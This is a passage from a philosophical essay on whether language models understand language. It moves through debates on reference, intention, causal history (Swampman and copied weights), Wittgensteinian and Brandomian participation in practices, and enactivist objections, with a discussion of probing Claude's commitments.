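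Now suppose that a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and later produces it. Luke didn't need to be acquainted with Peano, have substantial true beliefs about him or be able to tell him from Gödel, so the model's lack of these things can't stop its word from referring. But Luke does belong to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the question is whether the model does too. They think models look more like Luke than like the ants, because models use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

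If reference does pass along such chains, training on other models' text need not break them. A name may still lead back to Peano after passing through three models, just as it may after reaching Luke through three textbooks.

Much of the octopus argument is compatible with this conclusion, because Bender and Koller ask whether a system could learn what its words stand for, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words stand for anything. The octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though the octopus wouldn't recognise one.

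Mandelkern and Linzen argue that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy typed the sentence about Peano, most of us would accept that he had referred to Peano. But Izzy also types "Get me out of here!", and a critic could say that he belongs to our community because he wants things and asks us for them. The example answers the worry about isolation, but it doesn't show that a model meets any other requirements for belonging to the community.

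### Intentions, libraries and librarians

Kripke held that someone who borrows a name has to intend to keep its reference. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. When a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think that nothing settles this when a model produces the same sentence.

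They don't demand a conscious plan. An intention can be implicit, as long as a thought with a certain content explains what the speaker says. They deny that models meet even this standard, partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in either sense. That is true only of the list that enters the first layer, before attention has added information from the surrounding words.

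Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model asked for directions has no memories of the places that it could consult, only information about which tokens go together. But Claude relied on features for Texas when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. By their own standard, these features seem to have content that explains Claude's answer. They could reply that the features aren't really about Texas. The dispute would then be about what gives internal states their content, and appealing to intentions wouldn't help resolve it.

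Others try to explain reference without the intention. As Millière and Buckner report, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training data, whereas the owner of the aardvark breaks with earlier use. Jessica Pepp holds that even mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library is full of meaningful sentences, but it doesn't mean anything by them. On the library view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model's sentences inherit their meaning from the human text it trained on. Even new sentences can inherit meaning this way, because the model copies individual words and combines them in ways that depend on what made the original text intelligible.

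The library view has trouble with new names. Suppose a model draws a house out of keyboard characters, calls the chimney "Smokey" and keeps using the name correctly. No causal chain leads from the training data to that chimney. A person could name it, because people have beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have them too, if ascribing beliefs and intentions to models is the best way to explain what the models do. Pepp proposes something more modest, a basic capacity to have a particular object in mind.

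### Referring to elms without understanding them

A book about Peano refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the book understands anything. Speakers can also refer to things they barely understand. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But if he had pointed to an elm and said "That's a beech", he would have said something false, so his word "beech" must have referred to beeches. It referred to them partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts who can tell the trees apart, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour.

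Suppose we test such a speaker on the four capacities. He can't explain why Dutch elm disease spares beeches or say how the two trees' leaves differ. If he is told that one elm has lopsided leaves, he doesn't know whether to expect the same of the next, and he won't notice if a guide mislabels a beech. He still refers to elms as successfully as a botanist does, even though he understands almost nothing about them.

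Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are entirely right, their argument therefore shows very little about understanding, and they don't claim otherwise. They argue only that models' words may refer, and set aside whether the models themselves refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that connecting a model's internal states with the world is unlikely to be enough for understanding.

Reference can supply the object that understanding is about. The botanist understands elms, and not some identical-looking tree on Twin Earth, because of the trees that she and her teachers have dealt with. Such links may be necessary for understanding elms in particular, but they can't explain why she understands elms better than Putnam did, since he had them too. And some understanding needs no such object. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although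 it refers to nothing, and an engineer can understand why no such machine would work.

### Søgaard's map of the debate

Søgaard sorts the debate by whether models have inferential semantics, a grasp of how words and sentences relate to one another, and whether they have referential semantics, a link between words and the world. He finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
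|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| World models | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because its words come from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and links to people |

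He places Bender and Koller in the first row, Piantadosi and Hill in the second, and Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth. He suspects that defenders of "syntax only" really hold "inference only", because models draw correct inferences that they can't have memorised. If he is right, the serious disagreement is over reference.

Søgaard's main objection to communicative chains is that they are too easy to acquire. If a causal connection to human text were enough for understanding, even a model that had learnt only that capital letters often follow full stops would understand language. He also imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting points. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on a chance association between Benny and doors. The first seems to understand the sentence better, although both have the same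 links to the community.

These are strong objections to the idea that links to a community amount to understanding. They don't count against the more modest claim that such links let words refer, because both models' "door" could refer to doors. Søgaard proposes that different words get their reference in different ways, names mostly through chains of speakers and colour words mostly through the structure of a model's internal states. This fits the examples well, because no amount of internal structure would distinguish Peano from another man who fitted everything Luke believed, whereas colours have a rich pattern of similarities that a model can mirror.

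He lists Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who think only chatbots can refer. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes, they also accept that some models can do so in limited domains without human feedback. But they give feedback a special role.

### How training could give a state a function

Their reason is that a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a state in a frog's brain. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, we have to know what the state is supposed to detect. Many philosophers find the answer in the state's history. Natural selection preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies.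 Learning can also select states for what they do.

Pre-training looks like the wrong kind of history for this purpose, because it selects a model's internal states for predicting words. If most of the training text said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, pre-training would favour states that led to "Sydney". But when people prefer accurate answers, post-training on their judgements selects states partly because they help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can give those states the function of tracking the world.

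The argument depends on what the feedback rewards. People who can't check an answer may prefer the one that sounds best or flatters them, and the states would then acquire the function of pleasing people. The argument is stronger when the reward depends on a test of the answer, such as whether code runs correctly. Even then, a state can have a function and perform it badly, just as a clock that loses ten minutes an hour still has the function of telling the time. As with elms and beeches, the right history can determine what a state is about without determining how much the system understands.

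### Swampman and copied weights

None of this shows whether understanding requires the right history. To test that, we need two systems that differ only in their histories. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to go on writing philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman recognises nobody, because it has never met anyone, and doesn't mean anything by "house", because it never learnt the word.

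Most people find this hard to accept. Ruth Millikan, who had described a similar double in 1984, accepted it because of her theory of functions. On that theory, hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped, so a heart that can't pump is still a heart, but a defective one. Its present structure alone doesn't make it defective rather than just different. She thought that false beliefs are failures in the same sense. A being with no history would then have no beliefs and, strictly speaking, no heart. She offered this as a theory of what beliefs are, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, not of how we use the word "belief", so she gave little weight to our surprise at an imaginary case.

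Fred Dretske imagined lightning in a scrapyard producing a perfect copy of his Toyota, with a dashboard needle that didn't move when someone filled the tank. This would be a fault in a real Toyota but not in the copy, because nobody designed the copy's needle to measure fuel. Dretske also thought that history explains how meaning can affect behaviour. When an animal learns, an internal state comes to control its movements because of what the state indicates, and Swampman's states have no such history.

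These are good reasons to think that being wrong requires a standard and that history can supply one, but weaker reasons to deny that Swampman understands anything. Suppose that on his first day he explains perfectly why ice floats in water and solid wax sinks in melted wax. According to Davidson, he has only made noises. On his view, after a few months of contact with ice, water and other people, Swampman would have the history he needs for his words to mean something. He would have gone from no understanding of density to an excellent understanding without learning anything about it.

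Defenders of the verdict can point out that other things change status in this way. A metal disc that came from nowhere could become a coin if a government adopted it. But this comparison helps them only if understanding is a status, like being legal tender, rather than a competence.

No language model will come about by chance, as Swampman did. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, and if each takes up 16 bits, a random number generator would produce the full set roughly once in 10 to the power of 38 billion attempts. When researchers find an orderly structure in a network, they can therefore be sure that something in the network's history produced it. Chen and colleagues reason the same way about EQUATION, whose formula is good evidence that real measurements somehow shaped it.

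Identical models with different pasts are much more realistic, because people copy weights all the time. Søgaard imagines a developer training a model on human feedback when it is already so good that none of its weights change. If only feedback can provide reference, the model understands language after this training, but a copy made before the training does not. Once people had copied and shared both files online, there would be thousands of identical models of which only some understood language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

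A property can depend on the past. In Davidson's example, two patches of skin can be exactly alike although only one is sunburnt, because only one was burnt by the sun. A defender of feedback can add that selection doesn't require change, since natural selection also preserves traits that already work. The feedback would then have given the model's states a function by approving them without changing them.

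This makes the view consistent, but it also makes the difference between the two models look like a certificate that only one of them has. A doctor would treat the two burns the same way. If she asked both models the same question with the same settings, any given answer would be equally likely from either, so she would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

### The therapist and the second Alex

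The claim that history is part of understanding itself is most attractive when it is about understanding a particular person. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist and two people named Alex. The therapist has never met the second, Alex B., who resembles the first in every relevant way.

Suppose Alex B. walks in and the therapist takes her for Alex. If it says that she finds her father's criticism harder to bear than anyone else's, it is right, and its advice suits her as well as it suits Alex. But if it says "As you told me on Tuesday", it is wrong, because she told it nothing. It seems natural to say that the therapist understands Alex and has merely been lucky with Alex B. The sessions determine whom its understanding is about, much as the name on an envelope determines which of two identical twins a letter is for, but they don't make that understanding any deeper. To find out how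 well it understands Alex, her doctor would have to ask it questions about her or examine how it arrives at its answers.

It is harder to see what causal history would contribute to understanding more general subjects, such as addition. Addition has no double that a model could have encountered instead, and numbers don't cause anything, so no causal chain can lead back to the number 7 as one leads back to Peano. A model's word "seven" may still depend on a community of speakers for its meaning. But if two systems use the same procedure to add, explain addition and correct mistakes, a difference in their histories gives no clear reason to say that only one of them understands addition.

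### Whether "non-accidental" brings history back in

The organisation account is supposed to depend only on what is inside a system now. Yet Queloz and Beckmann require the match between a model's circuitry and its subject matter to be "non-accidental". This could mean that the subject matter must have helped to produce the match, as when training on sums shapes the circuit that adds. It could also mean only that the match is reliable, so that it would also hold for untested cases. A randomly generated copy of Llama would fail the historical requirement. It would meet the reliability requirement, because its 28 neurons would add exactly as the original's do.

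The second reading better fits their purpose, which is to explain when a doctor can trust a model's next answer. A reliable circuit supports that trust however it arose. The circuit's history is still useful evidence, because a procedure that training has refined on many sums is unlikely to match addition only on the few that researchers tested.

Another part of the definition is harder to separate from history. Queloz and Beckmann say that the match must hold under an "independently warranted interpretation" of the model's internal states. Llama's neurons compute 8 + 6 both for a plain sum and for the month six months after August, and the same computation would work for counting houses along a street. A particular run is presumably about August because the question contains the word "August", and if Kripke and Putnam are right, what that word refers to depends on how people have used it.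 On the organisation account, we can assess how well Llama adds without looking into the past, but we probably need the history of the word to say that the answer is about a month.

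## Whether understanding requires having taken part in a practice

People's past use of the name may connect a model's words with Giuseppe Peano, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for the claims the model produces about him. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau points out that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements, and shifts the focus from reference to commitment and accountability. Some philosophers think that understanding itself depends on both. They count explaining and criticising as understanding only if other people have trained the speaker in a shared practice and can hold the speaker to what was said.

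Suppose a pupil and a language model both explain that ice floats because it is less dense than water. The pupil learnt to talk about density among people who corrected her. If she says tomorrow that ice is denser than water, her teacher can remind her of today's answer and ask which she means. On the view that understanding requires having taken part in a practice, others must have corrected the speaker in the past and must be able to hold the speaker to account now. A speaker could meet either condition without the other.

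### Training, rules and forms of life

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learnt to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. The numbers up to 1,000 fit more than one rule, including "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Wittgenstein also asks what makes 1,002 the correct next number.

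A formula in the pupil's mind can't settle this, because he could still apply it in his own odd way. A rule for applying the formula would need a further rule for applying that one, and so on without end. His regular behaviour can't settle it either. If whatever he regularly does sets the standard, 1,004 meets it and he can never make a mistake. The philosopher Robert Brandom calls these two failed explanations "regulism" and "regularism", as Sambrotta (2026) explains in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*.

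Wittgenstein's own answer is that justifications end in a practice. Adults train children to count before the children can understand any reason for counting that way. His word for this training, *Abrichtung*, normally refers to the training of animals. Someone trained this way who is asked to add 2 to 1,000 writes 1,002 without interpreting anything, and 1,002 is correct because that is how people go on when they count sheep or give change. He called activities such as ordering, reporting and joking "language-games", and the shared human activity and reactions behind them a "form of life".

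Fenoglio (2026) concludes in *Asymmetric Communication* that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. This would explain what a pocket calculator lacks, which the organisation account could not easily do. The calculator's circuits add correctly, but it has no place in such a practice because nobody can ask it to justify a sum.

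It is less clear that Wittgenstein's arguments exclude language models. In one of them, someone writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. Nobody, including the writer, could check whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's, so there is no difference between using "S" correctly and seeming to. This rules out signs whose use nobody could check, but a model's statement that solid wax sinks in melted wax is easy to check. Fenoglio accepts that the diary argument alone doesn't refute claims about language models, and relies more on Kripke's reading of the number series, on which no fact about an isolated individual settles what counts as continuing the series correctly. But a model that writes in English isn't isolated in this sense, since English speakers have already established what counts as correct. Kripke's reading supports the claim that a practice must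 exist before anyone can continue a series rightly or wrongly, but a further argument is needed to show that whatever understands "add 2" must have taken part in that practice.

### The parrot that says "red"

Brandom offers such an argument, building on Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote in 1956 that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red may pick out red things as reliably as a person does. But it makes no claim, because it doesn't treat its words as following from "That's scarlet", supporting "That's coloured" or ruling out "That's green". sotto voce's *The Space of Reasons* adds that a recorded voice announcing "the door is locked" asserts nothing, even if the door is locked.

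The parrot says "That's red" when it sees something red, but it can't work out what follows from that. A model trained only on text can, though it has never responded to a red thing. Models that also take in pictures can do both, so the comparison with the parrot doesn't by itself show what they lack.

For Brandom (2025), in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, the content of a sentence consists in its role as a premise and conclusion of inferences. He explains these inferences through the two kinds of standing that a speaker can have towards a claim. A commitment is something the speaker must stand by, and an entitlement is the right to have claimed it. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, sets out the three relations that connect them:

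- A claim p is incompatible with q if being committed to p prevents a speaker from being entitled to q.
- The step from p to q preserves commitment if anyone committed to p counts as committed to q.
- The step from p to q preserves entitlement if being entitled to p normally makes a speaker entitled to q.

People in a conversation keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. What follows from a claim depends on what else the speaker accepts. In Brandom's example, "It's red" supports "It's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but supports "It's unripe" if it is a blackberry.

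### How a challenge changes the score

Suppose Tom tells Jill that the berries in a hedge are ripe. She asks how he knows, and he replies that they are raspberries and that they are red. Jill picks one and shows him that the core has come away with the fruit, which happens with blackberries but not with raspberries. Tom agrees that they are blackberries, then takes back his claim that they are raspberries, and finally his claim that they are ripe. Jill's score for him changes at each step.

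| What happens | Claims Tom is entitled to | Claims Tom is committed to without being entitled to them |
|---|---|---|
| Tom says the berries are ripe | Ripe, ready to eat | None |
| Jill asks how he knows | None | Ripe, ready to eat |
| Tom says they are red raspberries | Red, raspberries, ripe, ready to eat | None |
| Tom agrees that they are blackberries | Red | Raspberries, blackberries, ripe, unripe, ready to eat |
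| Tom withdraws "raspberries" | Red, blackberries | Ripe, unripe, ready to eat |
| Tom withdraws "ripe" | Red, blackberries, unripe | None |

Tom never said that the berries were ready to eat, but Jill counts him as committed to it because she thinks it follows from their being ripe. Speakers are entitled to their claims by default. Tom loses that entitlement when Jill questions him and regains it when he gives a reason. When he withdraws only "raspberries", he corrects the mistake she pointed out but is still committed to the berries being both ripe and unripe. He has to withdraw "ripe" as well, and then he is no longer committed to their being ready to eat.

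These rules don't depend on how Tom reached his claims. MacFarlane notes that a speaker can defend "That apple is ripe" by adding that it is a red Winesap, even if he never inferred the first claim from the second. A player who is committed to a claim without being entitled to it also faces the same penalty however that came about. So the rules set no condition on a player's history or internal organisation. If they exclude language models, it must be because nothing a model produces counts as its own commitment.

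### Whether a language model can be a player

Fenoglio argues that when a person talks with a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people bear the commitments and their consequences, and the model's output has no standing until someone takes it up. Greater capability would not change this, Fenoglio holds, because being committed means having a position in a practice, which no test of behaviour can detect. On this view, even a model's accurate reports about its own internal states would not be commitments.

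The claim about consequences fits current arrangements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Fenoglio's other two conditions don't separate models from people as clearly. A model that finds a gap in someone's proof applies a standard of correctness, and its argument may be the person's only reason for agreeing. The person still decides whether to accept the argument, just as they would if a mathematician had found the gap. A letter that nobody reads also has no effect on anyone's score, whoever wrote it.

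Fenoglio treats whether models understand as a secondary question, but also writes that a model "cannot understand" because it doesn't participate in the practices that constitute understanding. A defender of the ability account can accept everything Fenoglio says about who bears the consequences and still reject the premise that understanding requires taking part in these practices. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position in the practice. If they could, a model might come to understand density because a legislature had changed the model's legal standing, even though the model hadn't learned anything about density.

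Sambrotta also denies that models understand, and asks what their statements are if they are not assertions. He rejects the proposal that a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does, because usually no identifiable person or organisation stands behind the content. He also rejects the proposal that chatbots are partial asserters, like small children, because he thinks chatbots respond to statistics about words and not to reasons. He prefers to say that they simulate assertion and that users treat the results as assertions in a kind of make-believe. The spokesperson proposal seems to fit the Air Canada chatbot better, since the airline plainly stood behind the content and the passenger was not engaging in make-believe when he bought his ticket.

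On the other side, *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) argues from Brandom's theory that any AI system able to play this game of asking for and giving reasons belongs in the space of reasons. This argument is a reason to examine how well a model plays the game.

### Keeping score on Claude

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (2026), tried this on a single conversation. In November 2025 Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and Claude recommended regulating them instead. Muhammad read the answer as committing Claude to the claims that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies, that AI companions can give "genuine comfort" to isolated people but carry risks such as dependency, and that a ban would therefore be disproportionate.

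In the first probe, Muhammad changed the vocabulary, asking Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, comparing AI companions to social media and dating apps, which governments regulate but do not ban. Muhammad objects that people choose less freely if companies exploit their loneliness. Claude should therefore have revised what it had said about free choice, or explained why exploitation calls only for regulation.

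In the second probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said that severe and widespread harm would make prohibition more defensible. But it never said its claim about comfort had been false, and it mostly treated the findings as hypothetical. Muhammad concludes that Claude could describe a revision but didn't fully make one. On this reading, Claude resembles Tom when he has admitted a problem but kept "ripe".

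But Claude probably had nothing to withdraw. AI companions could give genuine comfort and still do harm on the whole, just as alcohol comforts many people and damages their health. The findings count mainly against the conclusion about policy, which Claude did weaken. It was also reasonable for Claude to treat the findings as hypothetical, since Muhammad had only stipulated them. The test consists of three prompts to one model, and no person answered the same questions for comparison, so it shows very little about language models in general.

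Muhammad admits that the test is narrow, and considers the objection that many people would hedge just as Claude did. Muhammad replies that other people can later hold a person to what they said and treat a withdrawal as binding, whereas nothing binds Claude. But this reply would apply even if Claude had plainly withdrawn its claim, so the two probes couldn't have changed the verdict.

### A living body with something at stake

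A different version of the participation view comes from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which treats thinking and speaking as activities of living bodies. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that claims about what language models can do rest on the mistaken assumptions that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data can contain all of it. They regard language as a way of acting together, which involves bodily gestures and timing, and partners who adjust to each other as they talk. It is also precarious, because conversations and relationships can break down and the people in them have something to lose.

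They illustrate this with "algospeak", the coded words people use online to get past moderation software, such as "unalive" for "kill". Someone who invents such a word is trying to reach particular people and risks losing their account. A model can learn the word from examples, but it isn't trying to reach anyone and has no account to lose.

Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing context, which includes the whole situation where people use words, from "co-text", the surrounding words alone. A child can learn "cat" from a single example because cats, pointing and other people's behaviour already mean something to the child. A model has only co-text, and Durt thinks that adding cameras and motors would just give it more co-text. This last step needs further support, because the optic nerve also delivers only electrical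 signals to the brain. Enactivists can support it by saying that the signals matter to a living creature because it has to keep itself alive.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) develop this biological side in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that consciousness depends on the self-organising physical processes of metabolism and that abstract computation can't produce it, though they leave open the possibility that some artificial system might have the right processes. Their thesis is relevant to understanding only if understanding requires consciousness or the same kind of living organisation.

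The enactive objection is most convincing for words such as "promise", "sorry" and "goodbye", since someone who had never had anything to lose might miss much of what an apology does. It is much less convincing for "density", since a pupil who does not care whether ice floats may still explain density well. Written text also lacks gestures and timing, but this shows only that a model misses part of language, not that it understands none of it.

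### Feedback, text and memory as forms of participation

Defenders of language models can reply that the models have already taken part in a practice. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory suits these systems, and connect their norms with the human feedback used in post-training. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the better reply a higher score. If the preferred reply scores r₁ and the other r₂, training reduces the penalty

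−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The penalty is 0.69 when the two replies score equally, 0.13 when the preferred reply scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, while discouraging large changes from how it wrote before.

Sambrotta denies that training on human feedback initiates a model into a practice. A child's teachers treat her as having committed herself to something, whereas he thinks feedback only adjusts statistics about which words follow which. But the people who compare a model's replies judge which reply is better, not which words usually come next. Often that means judging which is true or better argued, although they may also reward flattery. Wittgenstein's own account starts with the kind of training given to animals, at an age when nobody holds a child to anything.

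A child later learns to ask why and may eventually convince her teachers that they were wrong, but a model trained by the method above receives only a score and can't dispute it. This makes post-training a poor example of people reasoning together. What the model learns may still amount to understanding, since people also learn a good deal from teachers they can't argue with.

Another reply is that text carries traces of other people's participation. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023) grant that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which models can capture, though written words are only part of that use. Durt adds that these patterns are so closely interwoven with human life that a model can make up for much of the missing context, but he denies that it understands, because he thinks understanding requires the context itself. Someone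 who learns about a royal court from memoirs also relies on such traces, but has already lived among people, whereas a language model has only the text.

Models also respond to challenges during a conversation. In an example from Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes that town's replica of the tower. Leighton accepts that this is real participation in language, and calls the ability behind it norm-sensitivity. But he thinks models lack norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise a claim as one's own and accept that one must answer for it. If a user corrects a model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model may thank them and then make the same mistake in the next conversation.

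Many assistants now keep notes between conversations and act through other software, so a correction can last and a bad decision can cause them trouble days later. Leighton replies that retrieving an old statement isn't the same as owning it. To own it, a system would have to identify the statement as its own, let it constrain what it says next, and defend, revise or retract it when a conflict appears. Researchers could test most of this by giving an assistant notes on a decision it made earlier, presenting a case that conflicts with it, and seeing whether the assistant reconciles the two without being told to.

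Leighton may not accept success as evidence. He says his analysis covers only current systems, but also that the gap is conceptual and better training won't close it. A successful test would still leave open whether the system is self-consciously aware of being bound, which leads back to the separate question of consciousness.

### A fixed model, a new model and a castaway

The first case is a model that keeps no notes and whose weights don't change through conversation. A correction affects it only until the conversation ends. Henry Molaison was in a similar position after brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form lasting memories of new events. He could talk with researchers and take back a remark, but he wouldn't remember the conversation afterwards. Nobody concluded that he had stopped understanding English. Understanding therefore doesn't require remembering a correction after the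 conversation ends, although being unable to remember it is a good reason not to hold someone to what they said last week.

A defender of participation will point out that Molaison had spent 27 years among other speakers before his operation. In that case, his understanding required that past training, not other people's continuing ability to hold him to what he said.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and, before any user has spoken to it, locks one copy in a safe and releases another. The released copy talks with millions of people for a year, but its weights don't change, so the two files are still identical at the end. If conversation with people gives a model understanding, the released copy understands why ice floats and the other doesn't. This is as hard to accept as the conclusion Søgaard found absurd, that only some of many identical models understand language.

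The defender could say that post-training had already made both copies participants, but then the participation view would not exclude language models. Or the defender could take Fenoglio's position that neither copy is a participant, because talking with millions of people isn't enough. This treats the two copies alike, but it makes participation depend on what others can hold a speaker to.

A person cut off from others is a problem for this condition. Suppose a woman living alone on an island records the tides, predicts them and corrects her mistakes when the tides don't match her predictions. After ten years she works out that the highest tides follow the new and full moon. She now understands something new about tides, though nobody was there to challenge her, use what she wrote or hold her to it.

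She could be held accountable if a ship arrived, but someone could also take the unused model out of its safe and challenge it. This possibility therefore distinguishes her from the model only if accountability means more than having to respond to objections. Her childhood does distinguish her, because other people taught her to count, write and give reasons. Without them she would probably have understood very little about the tides, so participation is a cause of her understanding. The case gives no reason to think that it is also part of what her understanding consists in, since what she grasped on the island concerns the moon and the sea.

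### Understanding a claim and answering for it

Brandom's theory involves both an ability and a status. In Muhammad's summary, grasping a claim means mastering its role in reasoning, that is, knowing what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. Questions about ice and wax test this ability. Being committed to the claim is a status that other people attribute to a speaker.

People can have the status without the ability. A minister who reads out a statement on bank capital is committed to it even if she didn't understand it, and journalists may quote it back to her for years. Conversely, a six-year-old may understand what it means to sell a bicycle, but no court would enforce the sale.

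A follower of Brandom can reply that both examples depend on a wider practice. The minister can commit herself to this statement because she is answerable for most of what she says, and adults are already teaching the child to answer for more and more. Something that had never been answerable for anything would be a different case. This reply is fair, and because of it the examples can't prove that an ability to reason could exist entirely without the status. But the burden of proof is still on those who say it couldn't. They would have to either identify something about density that a model fails to grasp because nobody can hold it responsible for what it says, or accept that "understanding" in their sense makes no difference to what anyone grasps.

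The case for requiring participation in a practice is much stronger for being a responsible speaker than for understanding. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to analyse one problem that arises without a responsible speaker, which is text that asserts more than its evidence supports. A reader may take an overconfident claim as settled and build further conclusions on it, and the model that produced the claim will never be held responsible for them. A model that understood the evidence could still write such a text, as a knowledgeable salesman can.

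Leighton therefore holds developers responsible for how they train a model, the organisations that deploy it for where they use it, and users for how far they rely on it. A doctor who acts on a model's diagnosis must answer for that decision even if the model understands the disease better than she does. Its understanding may give her good reason to trust it, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the patient can demand an explanation only from her, the hospital or the developer.
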